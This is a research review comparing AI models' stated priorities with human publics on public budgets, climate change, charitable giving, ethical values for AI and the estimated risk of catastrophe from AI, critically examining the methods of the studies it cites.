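Both groups moved towards the model's priorities and away from those of their own party. All of these changes except the Republicans' cut to veterans' services were clearly different from zero. But four of the eight were not statistically significant at the 5% level when compared with the control group: both groups' changes to welfare, the Democrats' to public safety and the Republicans' to veterans' services. About 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion on the allocation, so many treated it as an adviser rather than a source of facts.

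People who noticed the bias moved about as much as those who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, but Fisher and colleagues didn't assign that knowledge at random, so something else about these people could explain the difference.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite the experiment as a reason not to let models allocate public money on their own. It shows that a short conversation can change how people divide a budget, at least right afterwards and in a game with no real money. But the experimenters had told the chatbot which side to take. A model that gives housing a few points too many, without arguing for it, might have a much smaller effect. A Spanish finance official would also know far more about the budget than the participants knew about their imaginary city.

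## How much weight models give climate change compared with the public

Climate change is a useful test of which populations a model resembles, because concern about it differs so much between countries, parties and levels of education. But people can be concerned about climate change without making it their top priority, and few people in Gallup's global survey named the environment first. Nearly all the studies that compare models with people on climate change measure concern or issue positions, which don't show whether a model would rank it above other issues such as jobs.

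### The UN's climate survey, put to eight models

The People's Climate Vote 2024, by the UN Development Programme and the University of Oxford, is the largest opinion survey on climate change. Interviewers spoke by phone with 73,765 people in 77 countries and 87 languages. Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, put the survey's 15 questions to eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok-2, and small models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

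The survey measures both concern about climate change and positions on it. Some questions are about daily life, such as how often people think about climate change and how worried they are about its effects on the next generation. Others ask how well the respondent's country and big businesses are addressing it. The rest ask what should happen, such as whether the country should strengthen its commitments or whether rich countries should give poorer ones more help.

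The models answered in English and without a persona. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. For each of the 72 countries with published data, they then calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between these probabilities and people's answers, averaged over the questions. They also compared the models with four groups of countries: the G7 (seven large, rich democracies), BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), OPEC (oil exporters) and ASEAN (South-East Asian countries).

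The models were not clearly closest to any one group. Even the closest country was typically 0.34 away from a model, whereas similar countries were typically 0.13 apart. The answers of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's model, differed notably from those of people in China. Locatelli and colleagues found no strong evidence of a bias towards Western or developed countries on this subject, unlike Durmus and colleagues, who found a Western tilt across opinions in general.

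Answer collapse could produce a distance as large as 0.34 even where a model and a country agree. If 80% of a country's people choose one answer and 20% choose another, a model that always gives the majority's answer is 0.33 away from that country. If most models are this far from every country, a modest tilt towards one group of countries would be hard to see, so the study does not show whether such a tilt exists.

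Some of the distance may also come from questions that a model can't sensibly answer. The survey asks about extreme weather in the respondent's community, big decisions in their family, and their country's performance, but a model has no community, family or country. The researchers weighted each question by how much it shaped the overall pattern of distances. The question about the country's performance had the largest weight, and together with the questions about community, family and who in the country has had the most impact, it makes up 46% of the total. The models were much closer to people on two questions about what should happen, one on international cooperation and one on climate teaching in schools.

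### More concern than most publics

Locatelli and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, because distance doesn't show whether a model's answers express more or less concern than people's. They turned the answers to 14 questions into numbers, leaving out one whose options had no natural order, and found three factors that account for 69% of the variation. Lower scores are supposed to mean more concern.

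| Model | Daily life | Present action | Future action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.05 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| GPT-4o | 4.36 | 5.63 | 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.44 | 6.42 | 4.88 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.19 | 3.99 | 5.06 |
| Grok-2 | 5.87 | 7.73 | 4.77 |
| Phi-3.5 | 6.03 | 4.82 | 4.99 |
| Ministral | 6.36 | 6.84 | 5.38 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.53 | 7.10 | 6.12 |

The models generally expressed more concern about daily life, and more support for future action, than the average person in most countries. The main exception was Llama 3.1, which expressed less concern about daily life than the public in most countries. Most of the models were also outliers when the researchers considered all three factors together, because no country had the same combination of scores.

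The "future action" factor consists mostly of positions, such as support for stronger commitments, so only the "daily life" factor is mainly about concern. The "present action" scores are harder to interpret because that factor depends mostly on ratings of how well the country and big businesses are addressing climate change. If the answers run from "very well" to "very badly", a low score means that the model rated governments and companies favorably, which would not suggest alarm. Grok-2's 7.73 would then be the most critical answer in the table. The researchers describe the high scores of Llama and Ministral as negative assessments, which fits this reading.

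The wording of the options probably affected the results too. All eight models tended to give higher probabilities to options that were closer in meaning to the question. The correlation between an option's distance in meaning from the question and its probability ranged from −0.28 for Grok-2 to −0.54 for DeepSeek.

Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, similarly found that models expressed more concern about climate change than investors did. They compared ten models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Claude and Gemini, with American retail investors who were clients of the fund company Vanguard. Among the investors, 49% were very or extremely concerned about climate change, 25% were somewhat concerned, and 26% were not very or not at all concerned. The models answered "very concerned" in 82% of replies and "extremely concerned" in the other 18%.

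The prompt told the models to answer as American retail investors, so these weren't their default answers. But the role doesn't seem to have created the concern, because when Li and Yu removed it from the prompts for OpenAI's models, those models' preference for environmental and social causes became stronger. The investors also aren't a sample of the American public, and a model that always answers "very concerned" matches the view of one large group of them and leaves out the other half.

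### Knowing a public's view without sharing it

Researchers often ask a model to predict what people think about the climate, which is a different test from asking the model the question directly and recording its default answer. A model can predict a population's views accurately and still give different answers by default. Its default answer can also match the one most Brazilians give, even if its estimate of how many Brazilians hold that view is wrong.

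Locatelli and colleagues recorded the default answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, then asked the same questions again, telling the models to answer as "a typical citizen" of each country. This often brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of the country's public, so the model had some information about publics whose views its default answers didn't match. The instruction didn't help GPT-4o with some countries, including Pakistan, and it brought Llama no closer to several countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. The wording may have limited the improvement, because a typical citizen gives the most common answer, and a model that followed the instruction perfectly would still leave out minority views.

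### Which Americans the models misjudge

*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined predictions about much narrower groups. The researchers described each of 978 respondents to a December 2024 national survey to six models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. They gave the person's age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, region and whether they were religious. The models then answered 20 questions as that person, including how worried they were about global warming and when it would start to harm Americans. The questions measure concern, beliefs and positions, and because the models answered as other people, the study tests their knowledge of those people's opinions.

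The table gives the main errors in points on a 0–100 scale. A positive number means the models overstated a group's concern relative to the comparison group, and a negative number means they understated it. The estimates account for the other traits in the description except party.

| Group | Comparison group | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −2.1 |
| Black respondents | White respondents | +3.0 |
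| Liberals | Moderates | −2.9 |
| Very conservative respondents | Moderates | −7.7 |
| White women | White men | −3.0 |
| Black women | Black men | +4.2 |
| Hispanic women | Hispanic men | −3.7 |

The direction of the models' errors for women varies by race. White and Hispanic women in the survey were more concerned than men of the same race, while Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. The models predicted more concern among women than men in all three groups, understating the difference for white and Hispanic Americans and reversing it for Black Americans. (The Hispanic figure is not statistically significant at the 5% level.) The error for women as a whole is 2.1 points, which doesn't show this variation by race.

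Kim and colleagues describe the overall pattern as compression, because the models understated the concern of concerned groups and overstated that of unconcerned groups, bringing both closer to the average. Across the 20 questions, the models' answers varied 28% less than people's. Some compression is unavoidable, because people who fit the same description disagree with each other and each model gave only one answer per question for each description. Very conservative respondents, who are usually among the least concerned, were a large exception. The models made them seem even less concerned than they were, which looks more like stereotyping than compression.

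The biggest errors appear when race, gender and ideology are combined. The models understated the concern of very conservative Black men by 19 points and overstated that of very conservative Black women by 5. Among very conservative Hispanic respondents, they overstated men's concern by 10 points and understated women's by 14. These figures may be unreliable because the sample has only 105 Black and 135 Hispanic respondents. If 9.1% of each group were very conservative, as in the whole sample, all four figures would be based on about ten Black and twelve Hispanic people.

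The six models also erred in different directions on conservatives. Llama 3 overstated their concern by 7.5 points relative to moderates, while GPT-5 understated it by 2.7 points. An earlier study by Lee and colleagues, which used older surveys and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that the models underestimated Black Americans' belief in climate change, whereas these six models overstated it on average. The direction of one model's error is therefore a poor predictor of the direction of another's.

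### What people think others would pay

National averages seem easier to predict. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey asked people whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed that only 43% were. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to estimate the public's average guess in each country.

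One version of the prompt gave only the country's name, while another also gave the share of people who were actually willing to pay. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Model | Country's name only | Actual willingness added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

Claude and Llama used the extra figure well, estimating that people's guesses follow the real number but fall far short of it. GPT-4o mini and Gemini kept their estimates too close to the real number and became less accurate. So the title's claim holds for two of the four models. With all the background data in the prompt, Claude's error was 4.6 points, about the same as the 4.8 points for an ordinary statistical regression using the same data on the same test.

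The models might have reproduced the survey's results from their training data, since the survey appeared in early 2024, before the training data of Claude, Llama and Gemini ended. Powdthavee and Geiger consider this unlikely, partly because Gemini, whose data ended last, did worst. They also swapped the names of rich and poor countries while leaving the other figures in place, which barely changed the models' accuracy.

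All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users, although income explained only 11 to 27% of the variation in error. Qu and Wang, in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, similarly found that ChatGPT simulated World Values Survey respondents more accurately in Western, English-speaking and developed countries, notably the United States. Models may have learned most about Western publics, even on climate change, where their own answers don't resemble those of any particular public.

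The two studies found errors of similar size, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. Most of the errors that Kim and colleagues report are between 2 and 8 points, and Claude's average error across the 125 countries was about 5. The scales differ, so this is only a rough comparison. An error of 5 points may be small enough for deciding which countries most need a campaign to correct people's guesses, but it can still reverse the order of two groups whose real answers are close, such as Black women and Black men.

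None of these estimates shows how much weight the models themselves give climate change. When Claude correctly puts a country's guess at around 43%, it reproduces a mistaken belief about other people, and its estimate would be the same whatever its own default answer to the original question. The original question is more demanding than a rating of concern, because it asks whether people would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. But someone who says yes might be just as willing to give the money to hospitals, so the answer doesn't show whether they rank climate change above other issues.

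### When a model has to choose

The UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals include climate action alongside decent work, health and the end of hunger, so a ranking of the goals would test priorities directly. When Ipsos had people rank them, climate action reached the top three only in Great Britain. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy et al., 2025) asked five models how AI would affect each goal over the next ten years. Llama 3.3 gave clean energy the maximum score of 6 in all 100 runs, which means it predicted that AI would help a great deal with clean energy. Because these scores measure AI's expected effect on each goal rather than the goal's importance, they can't be compared with the Ipsos ranking.

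The models also differed greatly on whether AI and sustainability support each other. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o averaged 2.9, Llama averaged 5.5, and a comparison group of 105 people averaged 4.3. The researchers recruited these people through social media, so the group doesn't represent any country's public. *Surveying Attitudinal Alignment between Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews other research on the 17 Sustainable Development Goals and compares models' support for each goal with people's. A model can support all 17, so these ratings may not show which goals it prioritizes.

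Bush and colleagues included two questions that made the models weigh sustainability against AI. One asked which is the more important transformation, on a scale from 1 (AI is much more important) to 6 (sustainability is much more important). The other asked the model to act as a decision-maker in an organisation and divide a budget of one million between a green supply chain and AI for advertising.

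| Model | AI or sustainability (midpoint 3.5) | Share of budget for the green supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.91 | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.74 | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 3.62 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 | 3.41 | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 3.37 | 60% |

Two of the five models' averages are below the midpoint, although the researchers report that all five rated sustainability as more important than AI. Only DeepSeek's average is clearly above the midpoint, given how much the answers varied between runs. The budgets in the table also seem to contradict the questionnaire results, which the researchers argue they confirm. DeepSeek rated sustainability highest but gave it the least money, while Llama leaned slightly towards AI but gave sustainability the most. The choice of project may explain this, because preferring a green supply chain to AI-made advertising doesn't require a strong view about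 the environment.

Li and Yu give the clearest example of high concern alongside a low rank. They told the same ten models to answer as fund managers and rank six influences on a company's long-term value, including strategy, governance, and environmental and social performance. Real fund managers put environmental and social performance last, with an average rank of 5.01. The models ranked it fifth, with an average of 4.63, ahead of only capital structure (how a company finances itself). GPT-5, which expressed high concern about climate change when answering as a retail investor, ranked environmental and social performance at 5.23, lower than the managers did. Earlier OpenAI models ranked it higher, at 4.3 for GPT-4 and 4.08 for GPT-3.5.

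GPT-5's answers are compatible, since a person can worry about the climate and still think that a company's value depends mostly on its strategy. The ranking concerns profits rather than national problems, and it combines climate with social issues such as the treatment of suppliers. Still, it shows that a rating of "very concerned" is weak evidence of what a model will put first.

Another question in the same study weighed environmental and social improvements against investors' returns. A third of the fund managers would accept no loss of returns, an answer that no model gave. About two thirds of the models' replies accepted some loss, compared with roughly a quarter of the managers' replies. Most of the model replies that accepted a loss limited it to a tenth of a percentage point a year.

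None of these studies compares a model's default choice between climate change and jobs with the public's choice. The budget exercise for Spain and Germany made models fund the environment and employment from the same sum, but it had no budget from the public to compare with theirs. The closest survey question, from the World Values Survey, asks people to choose between the environment and economic growth and jobs, but the GPT-3.5 experiment used it to test how well the model predicted people's answers, not what the model itself would choose.

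*The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 questions to models in eight differently worded prompts, including the one about choosing between the environment and jobs. The answers to 56% of the questions changed with the wording, so a model's choice on this one would need to hold across many wordings before it could be compared with a country's.

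## Where models would give money, and the resemblance to effective altruism

A question about charity makes a model choose between problems, as a budget exercise does, so the answers measure priorities rather than positions. They also depend on the model's estimate of where a donation would help most. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find, through evidence and reasoning, the ways of spending time and money that do the most good. Its members concentrate on health in poor countries, farmed animals, and possible catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control.

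*The AIs seem like EAs*, a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that leading models typically answer such questions much as effective altruists would. Its author tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, two of them at more than one reasoning setting, for ten configurations in total. The author gave the models no persona, so these are their default answers.

### Ten answers about money and ten about jobs

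The first question was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" The second was "What are the best jobs for a person to take, morally speaking?" On its own, the second question mostly produced hedging, so the author added that people disagree and told the model to pick an answer anyway.

The author scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 3 if it named effective altruism (EA) as the right approach, 2 if it reasoned the same way without using the name, 1 if it only cited an idea or organisation associated with EA, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, and 0 if it did none of these. On money, two answers scored 3, three scored 2, two scored 1 and three scored 0. On jobs, two scored 3, five scored 2 and three scored 1.

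The table shows how many of the ten answers listed each cause and how many ranked it first or second, including ties for second.

| Cause | Money: listed | Money: first or second | Jobs: listed | Jobs: first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Catastrophic AI risk | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Other catastrophic risks | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Animal welfare | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

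The models put health in poor countries first when they had money to give, and catastrophic risks first when they recommended a career. These answers can be consistent, since someone might think malaria charities need money and AI safety needs people. So neither question alone shows how a model ranks the problems.

The post slightly overstates how closely the answers about giving money resembled effective altruism. It says that two of the three answers that scored 0 ranked AI risk highly, but one ranked it third out of four causes and the other ranked it last.

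The author argues that developers sympathetic to EA probably didn't create the pattern on purpose, because it was no stronger in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini. The scores support this, since the Claude and Gemini configurations each averaged 1.8 over both questions and the GPT ones averaged 1.5. But each average comes from only six answers, and the three settings of Gemini 3 scored 0, 0 and 3 on the same money question.

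### What other people found

Several readers ran their own tests in the comments. One pointed out that Claude can see a user's saved instructions even in incognito mode, which the author had used to avoid being recognised. This reader put the money question to the same models and a few others through OpenRouter, a service for using models outside their own apps, and got similar answers, so saved instructions probably don't explain the results. Another reader suspected that models can guess who is asking from the wording alone and subtly flatter them. The OpenRouter test can't rule that out. The author also thought that being in the San Francisco Bay Area might have influenced the answers.

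The author then asked their mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities and was less likely to prompt such flattery, to question the models. She used the free versions and asked each model by name what it would do with some money to give away. Claude's answer scored 2, ChatGPT's 1 and Gemini's 0. Most of the difference from the first test seemed to come from the free version of ChatGPT, but her wording also made the paid version's answers less EA-like. The author added a caveat to the post that the results were "more prompt-sensitive than I'd thought".

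Changing the language of the prompt mattered less. A reader who tried French and Spanish on ChatGPT and Gemini found little difference from English, though the answers varied a lot between attempts. Chinese models also recommended EA charities. DeepSeek V4 Pro suggested funds run by GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and EA Funds, and Qwen and Kimi gave similar answers. These three models were prompted in English, so their answers don't show what they would recommend if asked in Chinese.

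Another set of prompts asked about religious giving, including a Jewish user's charitable obligations (tzedakah) and a Muslim user's voluntary donations (sadaqah). Claude's answers mostly followed the religious tradition, but about one paragraph in five or six drew on EA. ChatGPT suggested that the Jewish user give 10 to 20% to high-impact global charities, alongside Jewish and local causes. These answers are weaker evidence of a model's own priorities than the default answers, because the user's religion shaped the advice.

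One reader asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek how they would distribute a million dollars, and none of them gave anything to animals. The reader wasn't logged in, so probably got the weakest models available. But even in the original test, only three of the ten answers about the money mentioned animals.

### Questions that mention a cause

People rarely ask where to give money without already having a cause in mind. One reader argued that effective altruists and people close to them may have written most of the good text on this question, so a model could just be giving the most common answer to an unusual question. The reader suggested a different prompt, in which a parent has just taken a child to hospital, feels lucky compared with other parents, and asks how to help. Gemini's answers to that prompt contained nothing like effective altruism.

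The author replied that the original question didn't require an impartial answer, since a model could have chosen a cause related to AI or one favored by its developer. That's true, but it doesn't answer the objection. If models learned their answer from the few people who discuss giving in general, they could sound like effective altruists on that question and like everyone else when a prompt mentions a specific cause, such as a hospital.

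An earlier test with more ordinary questions suggests that something like this happens. In January 2026, *Answer Engine Optimisation* put six questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched evidence-based charity recommendations. The average was 4.3 for "what are the best charities in the world" and 3.2 for "how do i help more people". A question about the best non-profits in Africa averaged 2.2, and the models mostly listed large organisations. The average was 1.3 for "how can i help animals", where the models discussed pets and wildlife and almost ignored farmed animals.

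Even on the broad questions, all three models devoted at least a third of their answers to local charities and causes the user personally cares about. The test took an hour, and the testers acknowledge that their scoring was biased. They also found that ChatGPT based much of one answer on a single website of doubtful quality, so some of these answers may reflect search results more than training.

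Grok had the highest average in January, at 3.7. In May, a version of Grok ranked health in poor countries last of the four causes it would fund and scored only 1 on both questions. Whole Whale, a consultancy, describes Grok's and OpenAI's charity recommendations as heavily influenced by EA, but found that Grok was the most likely model to suggest the crowdfunding site GoFundMe.

### What Americans give to

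Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*. Religion received 23%, human services 15% and education 14%. By contrast, models put health in poor countries first in eight of their ten answers about where to give money.

These totals are an imperfect measure of the public's priorities, because a billionaire's gift counts for more than thousands of small ones. Fortune (2026) reports that individuals gave only 64% of the money, and much of the rest came from foundations, bequests and companies. People also give to their own church or old school, which a model doesn't have. It would be fairer to compare models with people who are asked how they would donate money given to them for that purpose.

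Surveys about the importance of causes avoid some of these problems. In 2024, about 2,000 American adults rated how important it was to tackle various problems in the world. Cancer and mental health got the highest ratings, and global health and development came near the middle. Pandemic preparedness, AI risk and farmed animal welfare were all in the bottom half. Seven of the ten jobs answers put AI risk first or second, which is a long way from the American public's order. (The next section compares people and models on AI risk in more detail.)

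Concern for health in poor countries is less useful for telling effective altruists from everyone else. In the Ipsos ranking of the UN's development goals, ending hunger or ensuring good health came first in most countries. A model that gives its money to malaria charities could therefore resemble much of the world's public. The concern about AI and the habit of comparing charities by lives saved per dollar are stronger signs of effective altruism. On farmed animals, most of the models are closer to the public than to effective altruists.

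### A movement of a few thousand people

Effective altruists are a tiny population compared with those that national surveys cover. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had 926 highly engaged respondents in its 2019 survey of the movement. It estimated that the movement had about 2,300 highly engaged people and about 6,500 active members, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000 for the latter. The movement's size has probably changed since then. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline.

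More than half of the respondents to Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* lived in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia, and about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries. Elsey and Moss note that most writing about EA is in English. Of the respondents, 69% were men and 75% were white, and the median age was 31. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 86% weren't religious, over 90% had a degree or were studying for one, and 20% had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 20 universities. People who are less involved in the movement may be less likely to answer these surveys, and so may be underrepresented in the figures.

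The 2024 survey also asked how the movement should divide its resources. On average, respondents allocated about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to the long-term future (including catastrophic risks) and 24% to animals. The most engaged respondents allocated more to the long term than to people today, while the less engaged did the reverse. The models' answers about money look more like those of less engaged members, while their answers about jobs look more like those of the most engaged.

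When a prompt asks a general question about doing good, models may resemble a small, highly educated and mostly English-speaking group more than any national public. This would be a different kind of Western tilt from the one in the World Values Survey comparisons, because most Western donors don't share this group's priorities either. The evidence is still informal, consisting of one answer per configuration, scored by one person, and some readers' experiments.

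*Story Imprinting* (2026) may help explain why a model would resemble this group. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, linked the character to an elite or a non-elite university. The model gave future-focused answers to 54.8% of open questions about moral priorities when the elite characters had favoured future generations, compared with 21.1% when they had favoured people alive today.

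The researchers conclude that the model represents its assistant character as similar to people from elite universities. The model might instead just trust prestigious sources, although the researchers cite earlier work that found a source's credibility had little effect. The experiment also shows that these priorities are easy to change. GPT-4.1 chose a future-focused charity over a present-focused one 16.3% of the time before the training, and 69.2% of the time after training on stories in which the universities were assigned at random.

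### How to test the resemblance properly

Much of the method comes from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), by Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked five models which entity they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs from a list of 72 entities. They asked about every pair five times, varied the order of the names, and ranked the entities using Elo scores, the system used for chess players. In separate prompts, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to, and how to divide $100,000 between 36 of them.

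The models' preferences closely predicted their advice, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for the pairs and 0.80 to 0.91 for the $100,000. This suggests that a donation question can measure something stable in a model, at least when the wording stays the same. The study doesn't show whose preferences the models share, because it has no human comparison group.

All five models refused more often when a donation question involved entities they ranked low, so excluding refusals discards evidence about what a model would not fund.

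The dollar amounts models give also depend on the prompt's wording. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models divided money between people who had asked for aid. With a neutral prompt, the typical gap between people whose hardship had a structural cause and people who had caused their own hardship was $165. It rose to $280 when the prompt mentioned need and $381 when it mentioned merit. The models' ranking on this kind of judgment was more consistent than the amounts.

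A proper test would give people and models the same hypothetical $100,000 and the same list of causes, including religion, education and local charities as well as the EA ones. The people should include random national samples from several countries and a sample of effective altruists. Each model should answer dozens of times, without saved instructions, in several wordings and languages, and some prompts should mention an everyday situation like the child in hospital. The claim about EA would be supported if the models' budgets were consistently closer, measured by total variation distance, to those of effective altruists than to those of any national public.

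The researcher should also compare the models with university graduates in each country. If the models resembled graduates as closely as they resemble effective altruists, effective altruism wouldn't be needed to explain their answers. For open questions, the scorers shouldn't know whether a human or a model wrote each answer, since the forum's scale partly measures familiarity with effective altruism's vocabulary.

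Having models give away real money would be a further check. One commenter on the forum post runs a platform where AI agents choose which people in need to support. At the time, four agents had made 30 donations totaling $186.50, which the commenter agreed was too little to show much.

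## Which principles and risks of AI models put first

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared 23 models with the American public and AI practitioners (people who work on AI), using the same questions about the principles AI systems should follow, such as fairness and safety. The questions measure priorities among these principles, not among a country's problems. Nobody has yet asked models and effective altruists the same questions about charity.

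### What the public and practitioners chose

The human answers come from Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. After removing inattentive respondents, they had 516 people matched to the US census, 607 crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs such as labelling data) and 140 practitioners. Everyone did three tasks:

- Choose the five most important of twelve values for AI systems.
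- Rate the importance of values for a system in a particular setting. The settings were a clinic's diagnoses, a bank's loan decisions, targeted advertising and film recommendations, and the values were privacy, safety, fairness, performance, accountability, transparency and human autonomy.
- Decide which of two values should win when they conflict, for example when collecting less personal data makes predictions less accurate.

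In the first task, 76% of the public chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. They also rated most values as less important.

These practitioners may not represent the AI industry. Most answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest came from mailing lists at one large technology company. About 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political gap explains about 27% of the difference between the two groups on fairness.

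### Closer to practitioners on one task

Yamani and colleagues asked each question fifty times and shuffled the options. Their main analysis covers eight models, including o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between these models' rankings and each group's.

| Task | With the public | With practitioners | Models closer to practitioners |
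|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing five values | 0.47 | 0.79 | 8 of 8 |
| Rating values in four settings | 0.70 | 0.68 | 5 of 8 |
| Settling conflicts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 7 of 8 |

The researchers conclude that the models are generally closer to practitioners than to the public. That holds clearly for the first task, but the averages for the other two barely differ. The public and practitioners mostly agreed about the conflicts, so that task could hardly show which group the models resembled more. In the ratings, o1-preview was closer to practitioners (a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the public), while Microsoft's Phi-4 was closer to the public (0.74, compared with 0.48 for practitioners).

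Even in the first task, the gap is smaller than it looks. The models most often chose fairness (99% of runs), safety (98%), transparency (97%), accountability (94%) and privacy (88%). Practitioners had the same top five, and the public's top five differed only by including performance instead of fairness. Human autonomy came sixth for the models, at 12%. The other six values received about 2% of the models' choices, or roughly six of each model's 250. The order of half the list therefore depends on a few answers, but the rank correlation gives those places as much weight as the others. The researchers had also picked these eight models because their choices were the most consistent, a criterion that favours models with answer collapse.

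The models may have learned their top five values from documents rather than from practitioners. According to Jakesch and colleagues, published AI ethics guidelines largely converge on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, which are also the models' top five. A model trained on many such guidelines could reproduce the list and so match practitioners who had read them. The match could also reflect the practitioners' politics, since liberals in all the samples gave fairness more weight. Comparing the models with liberals outside the industry would help separate the two explanations.

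### High ratings and a low place for safety

The models generally rated the values as more important than the public or practitioners did. Five of the eight models consistently rated every value "very" or "extremely" important. Their rankings therefore depend only on the choice between those two words, and a slight preference for one could move a value several places. Practitioners gave lower ratings than the public, so the models' rating levels were closer to the public's.

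The correlations for the rating task partly reflect agreement about the settings. Each correlation covers 28 combinations of value and setting, and both people and models gave their highest ratings for the clinic and their lowest for film recommendations. A model that followed this pattern could get a positive correlation with both groups even if it rated all seven values equally within each setting.

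Subject to those limits, the models rated performance highest, followed by privacy and accountability, with safety second to last and human autonomy last. But the same values ranked very differently in the other tasks, including a fourth that Yamani and colleagues added, in which models ranked requirements for a piece of software.

| Value | Choosing five | Rating | Conflicts | Software requirements |
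|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | In 98% of runs | Sixth of seven | Beats autonomy and transparency | High |
| Performance | Never in a model's top five | First | Usually loses to privacy and fairness | First or second in three of four settings |
| Human autonomy | In 12% of runs | Last | Loses to safety | Below privacy, fairness and performance |

Safety's rating is low largely because most of the models didn't call it extremely important for advertising and film recommendations. This seems sensible, since bad film recommendations rarely cause injuries, but people's safety ratings differed less between uses. Jakesch and colleagues estimated ratings from 0 to 1 for a baseline member of the public, a white man. His rating for safety falls only from 0.80 for the bank to 0.71 for film recommendations, while his rating for fairness falls from 0.81 to 0.63.

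The low rating for autonomy is less distinctive. The same baseline respondent rates autonomy 0.62 for the bank and every other value 0.77 or higher. So the models and the public may well agree that autonomy is the least important value, at least for loan decisions.

In the fourth task, a value's rank could depend on how useful its particular requirement sounded, and o1-mini, one of the tested models, drafted the requirements before the researchers edited them. Still, models ranked safety low in only one of the four tasks.

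### A ten percent chance of catastrophe

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The models received the question in English, with no system prompt or persona, and answered it five times at each available reasoning setting (how much a model works through before it answers). These are default answers, but they measure beliefs about probability rather than priorities or positions.

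The question comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The research organisation AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | Models, 2026 | Researchers, 2023 | Researchers, 2024 |
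|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% | |

Kauk compares the models with the 2023 researchers, whose median was half the models'. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' median matched the models'. The distributions are still far apart. Of the 2024 researchers who answered any of three versions of the question, 26% put the risk at 25% or more, while hardly any models gave an estimate that high. The models therefore resemble the median researcher but don't reproduce the range of opinion on either side.

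The researchers are also an imperfect benchmark. Only about 10% of those invited to the 2024 survey replied, and its authors think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Other experts give different answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament in which experts put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

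Some of the models' agreement comes from Kauk averaging five replies for each model. By a rough calculation from the published reliability figures, single replies would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the averages. Even 6 points is still only about a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation of 23.

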